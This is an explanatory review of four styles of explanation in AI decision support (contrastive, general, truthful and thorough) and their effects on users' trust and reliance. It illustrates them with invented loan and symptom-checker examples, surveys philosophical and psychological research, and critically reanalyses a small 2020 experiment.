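# Contrastive, general, truthful and thorough explanations in AI decision support: how they differ and what they do to users

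## The four styles and how they differ in content

AI decision support is software that advises a person on a decision, which the person then makes. For example, a doctor may read a scan with a suggested diagnosis beside it, or a loan officer may open an application and find a recommendation to refuse it. Researchers often borrow terms from older work on human advice, calling the system the "advisor" and the person the "judge", who decides what to do with the advice. Studies of AI decision support surged around 2020, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), and typically used systems that pick one label from a fixed set, such as "approve" or "refuse".

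A bare label gives the judge very little to work with. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US military research agency DARPA, describes the problem this creates for people who must answer for a decision. A manager can follow the reasoning of a simple statistical model and defend the result to shareholders or regulators, but can no longer do this with a deep neural network. The review says explanations should convey how the system works, what mistakes it can make and what safeguards surround it. It accepts that explanations also persuade, but only as a consequence of understanding. This condition is demanding because an explanation can easily persuade someone who has understood nothing.

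### Six characteristics, four of them tested

An explanation style is the kind of content an explanation gives, as distinct from the advice it accompanies. The four styles compared here come from Retno Larasati, Anna De Liddo and Enrico Motta of the Open University in Britain. In *The Effect of Explanation Styles on User's Trust* (2020) they drew up a list of six characteristics of a "meaningful" explanation, meaning one that a person without expertise can make sense of. Larasati and De Liddo had already proposed a framework linking trust to the characteristics of explanations in a short workshop paper, *Building a Trustworthy Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2020). Four of the six became styles:

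- A contrastive explanation gives the reason why the system produced this answer and not a particular other one. The other answer is the foil.
- A general explanation is a short, broad statement that leaves out the details of the case.
- A truthful explanation contains only statements that are true of how the system works. Computer scientists call this property soundness or, for explanations of a model, faithfulness.
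- A thorough explanation covers all, or nearly all, of what went into the system's answer. The technical name is completeness.

The fifth characteristic is that explanation is social and interactive, meaning the recipient can ask questions in return. The sixth is that it depends on role, so a surgeon and a patient should get different explanations. The three researchers tested only the first four, using a fictional breast-cancer tool, perhaps because the last two are hard to fit into a fixed paragraph that every participant reads.

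For *AI Healthcare System Interface* (2021), Larasati and colleagues interviewed three AI specialists, three doctors and twelve lay people, and drew up 14 guidelines on what an explanation should contain, how the interface should word it and what the user should be able to do with it. The lay participants rated possible components from 0 to 10. The option to request more detail got a median of 10, the chance to ask open questions got 7, and adjusting the explanation to the user's education got only 4, because participants thought an explanation should make sense to anyone. The low rating is mildly surprising given the idea that explanations should depend on the user's role, but twelve people recruited through the researchers' own networks cannot settle the question. The researchers had also not yet evaluated the prototype they built from the guidelines. Role may still matter in ways that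 users do not ask for. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes clinicians checking an explanation against their training, while lay people form their opinion from it.

### One refused loan, explained four ways

In an invented example, Dana asks a lender for $9,000. A loan officer makes the decision with advice from a system that awards up to 100 points across six factors. The system recommends approval at 60 points or more and refusal below 55. Applications in between go to a senior colleague for a second look. Dana's application scores 52, so the system recommends refusal.

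| Factor | Dana's figure | Points | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayments on existing debts | 41% of income | 8 | 30 |
| Missed payments, last two years | one | 15 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | six years | 12 | 15 |
| Time in current job | five months | 3 | 10 |
| Time at current address | four years | 8 | 10 |
| Savings | $1,100 | 6 | 10 |

The toy version is useful because, unlike most real systems, it is simple enough for anyone to work out which explanations of it are true.

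A contrastive explanation might read: "Refuse, and not approve, because repayments on existing debts take 41% of income. At 30% or less, this application would have passed." This states a fact about Dana and what the system would have done if that fact were different. Suppose a figure of 30% or less earns 18 points, raising the total to 62. The explanation leaves out the other five factors and the other ways of passing, such as having no missed payment, which would have given Dana the full 25 points on that line and also a total of 62. The officer can compare the 41% with Dana's bank statements and, if the software allows it, type in 30% and run the case again.

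Changing the foil, the alternative outcome used for comparison, can change which factor explains the advice. If the question is why the advice was to refuse rather than to take a second look, three more points would have been enough to change it. A few more years in the job could have supplied those points, so time in the job becomes a good answer.

A general explanation would be "People with heavy debts for their income often fail to repay." This is a claim about borrowers at large, and it leaves out Dana's figures, the score, the pass mark and any hint of how close the case was. The officer could test it against the lender's records of past loans, but little in Dana's own file could show it to be wrong, because it doesn't specify how much debt counts as heavy.

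For the truthful style, suppose the officer reads: "The application scored 52 points and approval takes 60. The largest loss was on existing debts, with 8 points out of 30." This explanation is truthful because both sentences report what the system computed, even though they omit five of the six factors and the reason debts carry so much weight. The officer can't tell from the wording that it is truthful and needs the scorecard to check. A false explanation can look at least as good: "Refuse, because Dana has been in the job for only five months. With a longer record there, the advice would have been to approve." The payslips confirm the five months, but the explanation misstates how the system reached its advice, since full points for time in the job would have raised the total only to 59, one short of approval.

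The thorough version is the whole table, with the cut-offs, the bands within each factor and the source of every figure. It omits almost nothing about how the score was calculated, although the officer might still wonder why the lender chose these weights. The officer can check every entry and the sum. But reading it all takes time, and the officer has to work out unaided which of the six rows matters. This is a small task with six rows but would be hopeless with several thousand inputs.

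### Three different dimensions

The four styles vary different aspects of an explanation, so it makes little sense to ask which one is best. Contrast concerns the question the explanation answers. Generality and thoroughness concern how much it tells the user, and these two conflict. Truthfulness concerns how accurately it describes the system, whatever its question or length.

One explanation can have several of these properties at once. The sentence about Dana's debts is contrastive, truthful and short, while the one about the job is contrastive and short but false. A six-row table with the wrong weights would cover every factor and still be untrue.

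In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) explicitly separated truth (soundness) from coverage (completeness) because designers can set each independently. If a system adds up weighted features but the explanation describes a simpler set of rules, the explanation is less sound. If it describes the real procedure but shows only part of it, it is less complete. They applied this distinction to explanations of a music recommender, and one version covered a great deal but described a drastically simplified model.

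Lawmakers and judges have had to combine these properties because people refused credit are entitled to reasons. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the rule that covers such refusals, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. It requires specific reasons, so a lender can't just tell an applicant, "The application scored 52 and approval takes 60," even if that is true. The Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds a strict requirement for truth, since the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored. It also sets a minimum for how much lenders disclose, by forbidding them to omit a principal reason, and a loose upper limit, by advising that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

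The same document allows a contrast with other applicants to determine which reasons an explanation gives, even if the explanation never mentions it. One accepted way to choose the reasons is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed. Another is to compare the applicant with the average of all applicants. The two methods can give different results. Suppose people who only just passed average 14 points on debts and 23 on missed payments. Dana is 6 points behind them on debts and 8 behind on missed payments, so the notice lists the missed payment first. If all applicants together average 20 and 22, the gaps are 12 and 7, and debts come first. Both notices would be accurate, and neither has to mention the comparison behind it, since the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

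The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) called for a similar mixture of styles in a case where an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer can expect a description of the procedure and principles "actually applied" that is clear enough to show which personal data were used and how. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result may be an appropriate way to explain the decision. Handing over the algorithm, the most thorough disclosure available, is not an adequate explanation because it is neither concise nor intelligible.

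### Liking, trust, understanding and reliance

Studies of how explanation styles affect users often conflate at least four outcomes. Liking is how satisfied the user is with the explanation. Trust is what the user reports believing or feeling about the system, usually on a rating scale. Understanding is what the user knows about how the system reaches its answers. Reliance is what the user does with the advice, which researchers measure by whether the user's decision follows it.

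Liking an explanation, trusting the system, understanding it and following its advice do not always go together. The loan officer may like the one-line generalisation because it is quick, report high trust and follow the advice every time, yet have no idea how the score works. A colleague who has studied the full table may understand the system well and trust it less as a result. Even careful researchers can easily blur these distinctions. Larasati and colleagues sorted their lay participants into sceptics, the open-minded and enthusiasts by asking how likely each person would be to use a cancer-detection app. They treated the answer as a level of trust, but it is a stated intention, which differs from both a feeling about the system and an observed decision.

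Understanding has to be tested separately. Kulesza and colleagues counted the correct statements their participants made about the recommender, subtracted the incorrect ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10. For the loan system, researchers could ask loan officers to predict whether Dana would get approval after ten years in the same job. An officer who understands the scorecard would answer no.

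Higher trust is not a success in itself. Larasati (2022), in *Trust and Explanation in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describes the aim as lowering trust in an unreliable system and raising it in one that works well. The same holds for reliance, where it depends on whether the advice was right:

| | User follows the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
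| Advice is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Users overrely on AI advice when they follow it even though it is wrong, and underrely when they reject it even though it is right. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who underrelies by dismissing an accurate AI diagnosis. A user who accepts everything from a very accurate system will make few mistakes, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) does not call this appropriate reliance, because such a user is merely complying and cannot tell good advice from bad.

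This is why the share of advice that people follow is a poor guide to the accuracy of their decisions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows this with arithmetic that also applies to loans. Suppose the system is right on 20 of 30 applications and the officer follows its advice on 20. If those are the 20 on which the system is right, every decision is correct. If the officer instead overrules 10 pieces of good advice and follows all 10 bad ones, only 10 decisions are correct. The reliance rate is two thirds in both cases, but accuracy is 100% in the first and 33% in the second.

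Even the four cells of the table can mislead if nobody recorded what the user thought before seeing the advice. An officer who had already decided to refuse Dana, and then sees advice to refuse, has not relied on that advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts only cases where the user's first decision differs from the advice, so overreliance means dropping a correct decision for incorrect advice. This test is stricter than the table's, and it requires participants to commit to a decision before they see the system's answer.

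Rates also depend heavily on which cases the denominator includes. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answered questions and could consult two AI systems. When teams started out correct, the systems misled them in only 1.7% of cases, but this overreliance rate rose above 10% when both systems gave the same wrong answer. The teams missed 3.9% of the opportunities for help.

All of these measures require a known right answer, which laboratory tasks provide but lending does not. If the officer follows the advice and turns Dana down, the case belongs in the left-hand column of the table, but nobody can tell which row it belongs in because the lender never finds out whether Dana would have repaid.

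## What philosophy and psychology predict for each style

Philosophers and psychologists were studying what people want from explanations long before AI advice came with them. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from this research because most AI researchers seemed to rely on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. Most of the research concerns everyday explanations of events, such as why a space shuttle exploded or why a patient feels tired. The experiments typically measure which explanation people prefer, not whether it would help them make a decision.

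### The Difference Condition

Lipton (1990), in *Contrastive Explanation*, starts from the view that we explain an event by giving its cause. But every event has more causes than we would give to explain it. A fire needs both oxygen and a spark, yet normally only the spark explains it (Lipton, *Making a Difference*). Lipton selects among the causes by looking at what the questioner is comparing the event with, the foil. To explain why event P happened rather than foil Q, we must cite a cause of P that had no "corresponding event" in the history of not-Q, meaning whatever led up to Q not happening (quoted in Lavelle, Botterill and Lock, 2012, *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*). Lipton called this requirement the Difference Condition.

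In one of Lipton's examples, the philosopher David Lewis went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford. An invitation from Monash explains this choice if Oxford didn't invite him. If both universities invited him, the Monash invitation still helped cause the trip, but it doesn't explain why he went there rather than to Oxford.

We can apply the condition to Dana, whose loan application scored 52 when approval requires 60. Suppose the system approves another applicant, Omar, whose file matches Dana's except that repayments take 28% of income. Omar gets 18 points for this where Dana got 8, and so scores 62. Dana's heavy debts meet the condition for explaining why the system recommended refusing Dana rather than Omar, because they lowered Dana's score and Omar's file contains nothing corresponding. Dana's missed payment also caused the refusal, since Dana would have scored 62 without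 it, but it doesn't meet the condition because Omar missed a payment too and lost the same 10 points. A third applicant, Priya, has debts like Dana's but no missed payment, and also scores 62. The missed payment explains why the system recommended refusing Dana rather than Priya, but the debts don't, because Priya has similar debts.

Lewis had proposed a looser test, in which an explanation must cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q. Dana's missed payment passes this test even in the comparison with Omar, because it could never have caused Omar to be refused. Lipton objected to this sort of result, using the example of two patients with the same infection, only one of whom develops a complication.

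The condition is easy to apply when there are two actual cases to compare, but most contrastive explanations of AI advice concern only one, such as why the advice for Dana was "refuse" and not "approve". Lipton admits that it is hard to say what a "corresponding event" would be in a single case, such as a thermometer whose mercury rose rather than fell. Lipton also suggests that the second case is often a stand-in. When we ask why Smith rather than Jones fell ill, we want to know what would have been different about Smith had Smith stayed well. The ideal experiment would compare Smith with Smith, which is impossible. With software, the loan officer can do nearly that by changing 41% to 30% and running Dana's application again. Contrastive explanation may therefore suit computer programs better than it suits the events philosophers had in mind.

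Lipton leaves open what to cite when several differences exist at once, as is common in a system with many inputs. His condition also requires a cause that was present, while people often explain things by what was missing. Lavelle and colleagues give the example of milk that went off because Clover forgot to put it back in the fridge. The Queen didn't put it back either, but nobody would offer that as the explanation. They argue that contrast can separate the absences that explain an event from those that don't, but only after a significant change to Lipton's version. The same problem arises when a tool calls a lump harmless because the scan shows no irregular edge, since the scan also lacks countless other things.

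Miller argues that a contrastive answer is easier to produce than a full one, because the explainer needs to know only what differs between the two outcomes. It also takes the listener less effort to understand. Miller adds that a user who names a foil shows which part of the system they don't understand.

However, people usually leave the foil unstated. Miller gives the example "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "Because she was hot" works if the listener expected the door to stay shut, but not if they wondered why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, because being hot would explain either action. Using "not-P" as the foil doesn't help, since a proper answer to "Why P rather than not-P?" would have to list all the causes of P. Miller suggests using the normal case as a default foil, so a patient with a positive glaucoma result would hear how their case differs from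 a typical healthy person's.

Not everyone accepts that all why-questions have a foil. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, think people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them and plain ones when they are curious about how a fact fits into the world. A loan officer learning a new system might well ask a plain question, and would want a longer answer.

### Explanation as conversation

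Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, adds the listener to this account. Factors common to the event and the contrast case become background, and whatever differs becomes the explanation. The explainer must also follow the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of cooperative conversation: an explanation should be probably true, informative, relevant and clear. Grice's rule about quantity is that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more.

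Experimental evidence supports the idea that people explain in this way. In one study that Miller describes, participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight. They then explained the assault to someone they believed already knew about George's character, the circumstances of the fight, or neither. Participants picked out the unusual factors that the listener did not yet know. A fixed paragraph of AI explanation cannot adapt to what each user knows. Mueller and colleagues also note that explaining something people already understand may make them suspect that they have not understood it.

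Irrelevant information can also weaken the effect of relevant information. Tetlock and Boettger, again in Miller's account, asked people to predict the grades of a student called David. Some learned only that David studied 3 hours a week, or 31 hours a week. Others also got irrelevant facts about him, and their predictions were less extreme, with higher grades for 3 hours of study and lower grades for 31. Psychologists call this the dilution effect. It disappeared in a follow-up study when the researchers told participants that the facts had been picked at random. Apparently people assume that anyone who tells them something has a reason to. It is unclear whether this carries over to AI, because a user who thinks of an explanation as an automatic printout might not make that assumption.

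*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) has since formalised the conversational idea. In this account, widely recognised merits of explanations emerge from the aim of helping a listener answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

### Simple and broad explanations

The psychological case for general explanations draws on Thagard (1989), who proposed seven principles for how explanations cohere with evidence and with one another. According to Miller, the theory predicts that people will prefer explanations that cite fewer causes and explanations that cover more facts, other things being equal.

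The psychologists Read and Marcus-Newhall tested this in 1993 with stories such as one about Cheryl, who has gained weight, feels tired and has an upset stomach. Pregnancy would explain all three symptoms. Alternatively, she might have stopped exercising, caught mononucleosis and picked up a stomach virus. Participants rated the pregnancy explanation higher, whether they were asked how probable or how good it was.

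Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, saw a flaw in the test. If three independent conditions each have a 1 in 20 chance, the chance of all three together is 1 in 8,000, so participants might have cared only about probability and not about simplicity.

To separate the two, Lombrozo invented diseases on a planet called Zorg. An alien has sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease causes both symptoms, while two others cause one each. When participants weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation. Lombrozo then told 144 other participants how common each disease was. In the most lopsided version, the single disease affected 50 of 750 aliens and the other two affected 610 and 620, which made having both about ten times as likely as having the single one. Over a third of participants still preferred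 the single disease.

Participants behaved as if they had started out believing the simple explanation was about four times as likely as the alternative, and then adjusted for the figures more or less correctly. Most could also do the required multiplication when Lombrozo set it as a maths problem.

The preference for simple explanations also affected memory. In another experiment, participants saw individual aliens with and without each disease, and later estimated how common each disease was. Just under 7% of the aliens had the single disease. When the two-disease explanation was twice as likely, participants who still chose the single disease estimated its frequency at 19% on average, compared with 8% among those who chose the pair. Lombrozo thinks the choice inflated the estimate, rather than the reverse, because the inflation appeared only when the simple explanation was less likely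 than the alternative.

Later work shows that people do not always want the simplest explanation. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, illustrate why with a plane crash. If the landing system, the wings and the engine each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, a failed landing system is 1,000 times as probable as the wings and engine failing together. But witnesses also saw black smoke from the engine. If a landing-system failure would produce both crash and smoke only once in 10,000 cases, and the double failure always would, the odds become 1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 to 10, so the more complex explanation is now ten times as probable.

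Johnson and colleagues propose that people handle this trade-off with two rules of thumb, treating simplicity as a sign that an explanation was probable to begin with and complexity as a sign that it fits the facts well. The preference for simplicity was stronger when causes always produced their effects than when they did so only sometimes, and stronger for physical systems than for social ones. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, also found that the preference depended on how causes and effects were connected. It was strong when one cause competed with two to explain two separate effects, modest when they competed to explain a single effect, and reversed in a third arrangement. It is unclear whether users would treat a credit-scoring system as more like a physical system or a social one.

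A more basic problem with using these findings to support the general style is that the style is broad in a different sense. In the experiments, a broad explanation accounts for many facts of the case, as pregnancy does for Cheryl's three symptoms. A general statement such as "People with heavy debts for their income often fail to repay" accounts for no particular fact about Dana. Miller doubts that such statements satisfy anyone on their own. A student who asks why they got 50% on an exam will not be content to hear that most students got around 50%.

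The philosopher Elliott Sober is stricter, holding that a probabilistic hypothesis can explain why one thing happened rather than another only if it makes the first more likely than the second. If 30% of borrowers with Dana's debts default, that figure alone cannot explain why one of them defaulted rather than repaid, though it may still be a good reason for the lender to be careful.

### Nothing but the truth, and the whole truth

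A witness in court swears to tell the whole truth, which is completeness, and nothing but the truth, which is soundness. These are separate promises, as an invented tool for people with sore throats shows. The tool applies four rules in order and stops at the first that fits:

1. Trouble breathing: go to hospital.
2. Temperature of 38.5°C or more, and swollen glands: see a doctor.
3. Sore throat for more than ten days: see a doctor.
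4. Anything else: rest at home.

Sam is breathing normally and has a temperature of 39°C, swollen glands, a cough and a sore throat that has lasted four days. The second rule fits, so the tool advises Sam to see a doctor.

| Explanation of the advice | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| "Because your temperature is at least 38.5°C and your glands are swollen." | Yes | No, it omits the other rules |
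| "You scored enough points for breathing, temperature, glands and duration combined." | No, the tool has no points | It covers all four inputs |
| "Because you have a cough." | No, the tool ignores coughs | No |
| All four rules in order, with Sam's details | Yes | Yes |

The explanation about points would be harmful if Sam relied on it later. Suppose Sam's friend Lee has a temperature of 40°C, no swollen glands and a sore throat that began four days ago. Sam would expect the higher fever to make up for the missing symptom, but the tool would recommend that Lee rest at home.

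A sound explanation can produce the same mistake even though every statement in it is true. If the tool had told Sam only, "Your temperature is at least 38.5°C, which counted towards this advice," Sam might well have concluded that a fever is enough for that advice, because listeners who follow Grice's rules assume that a speaker has told them as much as they need to know.

A statement can also be true of medicine without describing how the tool works. "Fever with swollen glands can be a sign of infection" may be medically correct, and may be why the designers wrote the second rule, but nothing in the tool refers to infection. Miller would call this a justification, meaning a reason why a decision is good rather than an account of how the system reached it. Many general explanations are justifications, which a doctor can check against a textbook without learning anything about the software.

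Research on human explanation gives little reason to think that people can tell a sound explanation from an unsound one. Miller reports that people judge explanations mainly by their relevance, usefulness and fit with prior beliefs, and that probability matters less than one might expect. People may be even less likely to notice errors when the source seems neutral. Dodd and Bradshaw gave people an account of a car accident that contained false assumptions. People later recalled those assumptions as facts when the account came from a bystander, even if they had originally seen the correct facts, but not when it came from one of the drivers. If users regard software as a neutral bystander, they will probably accept false details in its explanations too.

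### Predictions for a user of AI advice

The theory of contrast predicts that contrastive explanations help most when the user has already reached a different answer. If a doctor thinks a lump is harmless and then sees a tool call it malignant, the doctor's own answer is the foil, and a contrastive explanation can point to the feature behind the disagreement. If the user sees the advice before forming a view, the system has to guess the foil, and a bad guess would produce an explanation that is true but irrelevant. Even a good contrastive explanation is likely to teach people only about the factor it mentions, so an officer who reads about Dana's debts learns nothing about how the system treats savings.

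The research predicts that people will find short, broad explanations satisfying and believe them readily, even when they are wrong. By analogy with the alien study, an officer who accepts "heavy debts" as the reason for one refusal may come to overestimate how often debts are the reason. The prediction is weaker for bare statistical statements, for the reasons Miller gives.

Truthfulness should make little difference at first, because users cannot see whether an explanation is truthful. Its benefits should come later, when users who understand the system's real rules can predict how it will treat a new case. A study in which each participant sees a single explanation and rates their trust in the system would probably miss these benefits.

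Thorough explanations should help users predict the system, provided that they read and absorb them. Dilution suggests that the decisive factor will carry less weight among a dozen minor ones, so users should feel less sure of the advice, whether it is right or wrong. However, Lombrozo cites a study by Tversky and Kahneman in which people judged a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet diplomatic relations to be more probable than the break alone. Two events together cannot be more probable than one of them, but the invasion made a better story. Extra details should therefore make advice more convincing if they form a causal story and less convincing if they are unconnected.

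These predictions conflict in two places, one of which is between completeness and brevity. Kulesza and colleagues advise designers to be sound, be complete and not overwhelm the user, and Miller points out that the third goal conflicts with the first two. The conflict may be milder than word count suggests. In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, Pacer and Lombrozo (2017) distinguish several ways of measuring simplicity, one of which counts only the causes that an explanation leaves unexplained. By that measure, "a job loss led to missed payments, which lowered the score" is about as simple as "a job loss lowered the score".

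The conflict between simplicity and soundness is harder to avoid. Suppose a system refuses an application because of two factors that matter only in combination. An explanation that names one of them as the sole reason is false, but many users will like it better. By Lombrozo's estimate, the two-factor explanation would have to seem about four times as likely as the simpler one before people divided evenly between them. A designer who tests explanations by asking users which they find most satisfying could easily choose the false one.

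Miller writes that when the goal is to generate trust, simplicity and generality could matter as much as likelihood, or even more, and that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if it gets people to act well. This view is hard to reconcile with Mueller and colleagues' position that persuasion should come only from understanding. It also assumes that the advice is good, which is what the user is supposed to judge.

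### From a preferred explanation to a better decision

Even if people seek a certain kind of explanation, we need a separate reason to think it improves their decisions. The best argument concerns learning. Miller reviews evidence that people seek explanations to build a better model of how something works, which they then use to predict and control it. If so, the explanations they seek should tend to teach them something.

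That holds for AI advice only if the habits behind the preference suit the system. Favouring the simple explanation is sensible with rare diseases, because having one is usually more likely than having two. It is not sensible with a neural network that combines thousands of inputs, because a one-factor account of its output is probably wrong. Telling people the relevant frequencies greatly weakens the habit. In Lombrozo's last experiment, the two-disease explanation was one and a half times as likely as the simple one. When participants had to work this out for themselves, 61% chose the simple explanation, compared with 17% when they read how many aliens had both diseases. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one had a much weaker effect, with 46% choosing the simple one.

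The explanation must also help users tell good advice from bad. Take 100 yes-or-no decisions and suppose that, without any explanation, users follow 70% of the system's advice whether it is right or wrong. A satisfying explanation might raise this to 90% across the board. A revealing one might lead them to follow 80% of the right advice and only 50% of the wrong advice. The number of correct decisions would then be:

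| | System right on 80 of 100 | System right on 40 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62 | 46 |
| Satisfying explanation | 74 | 42 |
| Revealing explanation | 74 | 62 |

The two explanations look equally useful with the better system. They differ only when the system performs badly, and then people are worse off with the satisfying explanation than with none.

An explanation can reveal wrong advice only if it reads differently when the advice is wrong and the user knows enough to notice. Suppose someone had mistyped Dana's debts as 41% of income instead of 14%. An officer could catch the error from an explanation that quotes the figure, but not from a general one.

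## The one experiment that compared all four styles

Most of the research behind these predictions is about how people explain things to one another. *The Effect of Explanation Styles on User's Trust* (Larasati, De Liddo and Motta, 2020) tested contrastive, general, truthful and thorough explanations on people reading AI advice. This short workshop paper is the only direct comparison of the four styles.

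### One scenario and four texts

The researchers recruited 48 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Eight of them had some medical expertise. Everyone read a short fictional scenario about an AI tool that examines mammograms. Each of the four groups, which had 11 to 13 people, read an explanation in a different style. Participants then rated six aspects of their trust in the tool on 7-point scales.

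Because each person read only one explanation, nobody could compare the styles and guess what the researchers hoped to find. But this also meant that different people rated each style, and some people give high ratings to everything. Such habits even out in large groups, but not reliably in groups of a dozen.

The texts differed in more than their style. Only some gave a reason for the tool's result, and the use of numbers was uneven. The numbers were also of different kinds. A similarity figure such as "95% similarities" is not a probability, although it looks like the same figure as "19 in 20".

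Larasati, De Liddo and Motta drew the six aspects of trust, which they call factors, from research on trust between people, trust in automation and trust in information systems, merging ideas that overlapped (*Human and AI Trust*, 2025). Trust between people depends partly on benevolence, the belief that the other person wants to do you good. Software doesn't want anything, so the researchers replaced benevolence with helpfulness.

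| Factor | What a high rating means |
|---|---|
| Technical competence | The system does its task accurately with the information it receives |
| Reliability | It works consistently, time after time |
| Understandability | The user can picture how it works and predict what it will do |
| Helpfulness | It gives adequate, effective and responsive help |
| Faith | The user expects it to perform well even where it is untried |
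| Personal attachment | The user finds it agreeable and suited to their taste |

An explanation should affect understandability most directly. The other factors are harder to judge from a paragraph of text. Reliability is nearly impossible to judge, because someone who has read about a tool once has not seen whether it behaves consistently. Many of the ratings must have been guesses based on a general impression.

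### Readers rated the general text lowest

Ratings differed between the four groups overall (p = 0.0033). If the texts had no effect on ratings, chance would produce differences at least this large about 3 times in 1,000. The group that read the general text gave lower ratings than the other three.

When the researchers looked at the six factors separately, only personal attachment differed between the styles (p = 0.02158). People who read the contrastive or thorough text rated personal attachment higher than people who read the general one. Ratings for the truthful text did not clearly differ from those for any of the others, so they don't show that it did worse than the contrastive and thorough texts.

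Personal attachment is the factor closest to liking, so people probably found the tool more agreeable when it came with a contrastive or thorough explanation. The experiment gives no good evidence that they thought it more competent or felt they understood it better. The researchers also collected preference ratings, but these measure liking too.

The low rating for the general text fits Miller's doubt that such statements alone satisfy anyone. In their comments, participants asked for the reason behind the tool's result, which also fits that doubt.

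### What a dozen people per group can detect

Researchers usually plan for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 0.05 level. For this experiment to have that chance when comparing two groups of 12 with an ordinary t-test, the true group averages must differ by about 1.2 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings spread around their average. If it is 1.5 points on a 7-point scale, which would be fairly typical, the averages must differ by about 1.8 points, for example 4.0 for one text and 5.8 for the other.

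Few changes of wording have an effect that large. Psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.8 standard deviations large, and this experiment would have detected a difference that size slightly less than half the time. It would have detected a medium difference, 0.5 standard deviations, only about one time in five. Detecting medium differences reliably would have taken about 64 people per group, or 256 in all.

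So the lack of a clear difference on five of the six factors is very weak evidence that the styles have the same effect on them. Even if the thorough text made the tool seem three-quarters of a point more understandable than the general one did, the experiment would probably not have detected it.

Small groups also make statistically significant differences look larger than they are. With 12 people in each group, two averages must be at least 0.85 standard deviations apart to count as significant. If the true difference were 0.5 standard deviations, every significant result in the right direction would overstate it by at least 69%. A larger study would therefore probably find smaller effects than this one did.

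### Correcting for six tests

The experiment tested six factors. If the styles had no effect and the factors were unrelated, at least one test would still give a p-value below 0.05 about 26% of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.05/6, or about 0.008, and the p-value for personal attachment, 0.02158, is above it.

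The correction is too strict when the tests overlap, and these do, because someone who thinks a tool is competent will probably find it helpful too. In a later survey of 300 people, Larasati and colleagues could not clearly separate reliability, competence and helpfulness from one another, or faith from personal attachment. The six factors may therefore amount to about three. Dividing 0.05 by three gives a threshold of 0.0167, which the attachment result still doesn't meet. It would pass only if the six factors counted as no more than two.

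The evidence for the overall difference is stronger. Its p-value of 0.0033 would be significant even as one of seven tests, for which the threshold is about 0.007, provided that the calculation used one overall score for each person. Treating all 288 scores (six from each of 48 people) as independent would make the p-value far too small, because each person's six scores are highly correlated. In the later survey, the correlations among the six factors averaged about 0.76, and at that level 288 scores carry roughly as much information as 60 independent ones.

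Judging by the statistics alone, there is fair evidence that something about the general text put people off. The evidence that contrastive and thorough explanations increase personal attachment is weak, and the experiment doesn't show how those two rank against each other or against the truthful text.

### Why a difference between texts may not be a difference between styles

Even if the general text did worse, its wording, length or tone could be the reason, since it was only one text. A different writer might have produced a general explanation that people liked.

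Adding participants wouldn't solve this problem. If equally general texts varied in appeal with a standard deviation of half a point on the rating scale, two of them would typically differ by more than half a point. With a thousand readers per text, researchers could measure a gap of that size very precisely, but they couldn't tell whether it came from the style or the wording. For that, they need several texts in each style, preferably by different writers.

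The uneven use of reasons and numbers also makes the styles harder to compare. Readers will probably prefer a text that gives a reason, whatever its style, especially as participants asked for a rationale. A number may make a text seem more precise. In a fairer test, either all the texts or none would give reasons, and the same would go for numbers. The researchers could also have varied style, reasons and numbers independently, but that would have required 16 versions (4 × 2 × 2), with three of the 48 participants for each.

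The eight participants with medical expertise are a smaller concern. An even split would put two in each group. But if one group of 12 had four experts and another had none, and experts rated the tool 2 points lower than everyone else, the first group's average would be about 0.7 points lower for that reason alone. The significance test allows for chance imbalances like this. Still, a study of lay users would give a clearer answer if it included only lay users.

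The experiment also had no group that saw the result without any explanation. Suppose trust averaged 4.5 with the general text and 5.5 with each of the other three (these figures are invented). If trust would have averaged 4.5 without an explanation, the general text made no difference and the other three raised trust. If it would have averaged 5.5, the general text lowered trust and the other three made no difference. If it would have averaged 6, all four explanations lowered trust. Without that group, we can't tell which case is true, so the experiment doesn't show that explaining the tool's result increased anyone's trust.

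### A truthful explanation of a tool that does not exist

The truthful style has a more basic problem, which is that the mammography tool did not exist, so the text could not truthfully describe how it worked. Participants read a passage that the researchers had labelled truthful. Their ratings show at most how people respond to that way of writing, not whether they can recognise a true explanation or benefit from one.

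Thoroughness has a similar problem. No system computed the answer, so nobody can list everything that went into it, and the text could be long or detailed but not strictly complete. Contrast and generality are easier to study with an invented tool because readers can see them in the wording. Contrast, for example, shows in whether the text mentions an alternative result.

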